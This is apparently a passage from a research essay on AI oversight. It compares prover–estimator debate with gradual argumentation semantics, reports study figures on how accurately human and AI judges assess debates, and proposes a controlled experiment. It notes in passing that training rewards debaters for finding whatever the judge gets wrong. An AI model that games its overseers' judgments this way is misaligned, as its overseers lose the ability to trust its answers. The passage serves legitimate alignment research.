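Debate relies on a judge at the leaf, which a gradual semantics does not need. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured how well people and AI models judge debates on unfamiliar topics. Their human experiments had 507 participants. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, in three turns each of up to 100 words.

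People who judged such a debate alone were right 41.3% of the time before reading it and 57.6% afterwards. Their accuracy started below chance partly because the study deliberately included many people with a mistaken belief about the general topic. A single AI adviser that argued for one side didn't help, as accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

AI judges started out much more accurate, but debate had mixed effects on them. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not statistically significant. The small Gemma 3 4B model had a statistically significant drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

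Judging errors like these would seriously affect the rewards in prover–estimator debate. Suppose an estimator gives a true leaf a probability of 0.8 and the honest prover bets that this is too low. If the judge is always right, the prover gains 0.2. If the judge accepts true leaves 90.4% of the time, the prover gains 0.104 on average. If the judge accepts them only 57.6% of the time, the prover loses 0.224 on average, even though its bet was correct.

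Leaves should be much easier to judge than these debates, because the judge only checks one small claim against evidence. The figures from Carro and colleagues therefore indicate what could happen if a debate stops while the remaining question still requires expert knowledge. But AI judges may be unreliable even on easy questions. Guan and Hou assumed that anyone with basic reading skills could answer the QuALITY questions, and still found their AI judges' verdicts noisy and only weakly related to correctness.

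A judge's confidence helps somewhat to identify errors. When human judges were at least 85% confident after a debate, they were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgements reached this threshold.

Panels helped human judges more than AI judges. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. If judges who are each right 57.6% of the time made independent mistakes, a majority vote among about 115 of them would be right 95% of the time. Real judges often make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less. Going from three to seven AI judges brought no significant improvement. Copies of the same model did worse when they had to agree on a verdict, and copies in the minority gave up correct views more often than they corrected wrong ones.

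A judge also has to be capable enough to follow the arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beats a single adviser only when the judge is above a certain level of ability. Accuracy measured before training may not last, because training rewards the debaters for finding whatever the judge gets wrong. Carro and colleagues used debaters that had not trained against their judges, so their results don't cover this risk.

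### A fair comparison

None of these studies ran prover–estimator debate and a gradual semantics on the same arguments. We can't tell from their results which is better, because they used different models, questions and measures. A fair experiment would give both approaches the same trees and the same initial estimates, and the experimenters would need to know the truth of every claim.

1. Build trees in which four subclaims must all be true. Some could concern short trial reports written for the experiment, with planted departures from the registered plan. Others could use the factoring problem, where the experimenters choose the primes and so know which interval contains a factor, while the models can't find out.
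2. Plant the errors in different patterns, but keep each subclaim true in three quarters of the trees. In some trees the errors are independent, in others exactly one subclaim is false, and in others all four depend on the same laboratory test. The text has to contain enough information for a careful reader to recognise the pattern.
3. Have one model state a joint distribution for each split. Four subclaims have only 16 combinations, so it can write out all the probabilities. The marginals become the scores in the QBAF, with each possible error as an attacker.
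4. Compare the probability that the joint distribution implies for the main claim with the strengths under DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, and with the model's direct answer. Measure both accuracy and Brier score.
5. Train both systems with the same number of judge's answers. The debate uses them to settle bets at the leaves, and the gradual system uses them to improve its base scores. Then test both on new trees.

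The fourth step would be informative even without training. With perfect marginals, DF-QuAD gives every main claim a strength of 0.316, which is correct if the errors are independent. If exactly one subclaim is always false, the correct probability is 0, and DF-QuAD's Brier score is 0.10 instead of 0. If the subclaims are either all true or all false, the correct probability is 0.75, and DF-QuAD's Brier score is 0.38 instead of 0.19. These differences are large enough to detect with a few hundred trees. The differences would disappear if the model treated every set of subclaims as independent, so the test would also show whether language models can use a joint distribution.

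The training step should follow the order that Guan and Hou recommend for future work. The experimenters would first check that the judge answers consistently, then remove incoherent splits and train the estimator alone, and only later train both players together. They could also reverse 10% or 25% of the judge's answers at random to see how quickly each approach gets worse.

The test also needs true claims with fragile arguments, in which all four subclaims are correct but neither model can confirm them. Otherwise, a system could score well by rejecting every argument of this kind.
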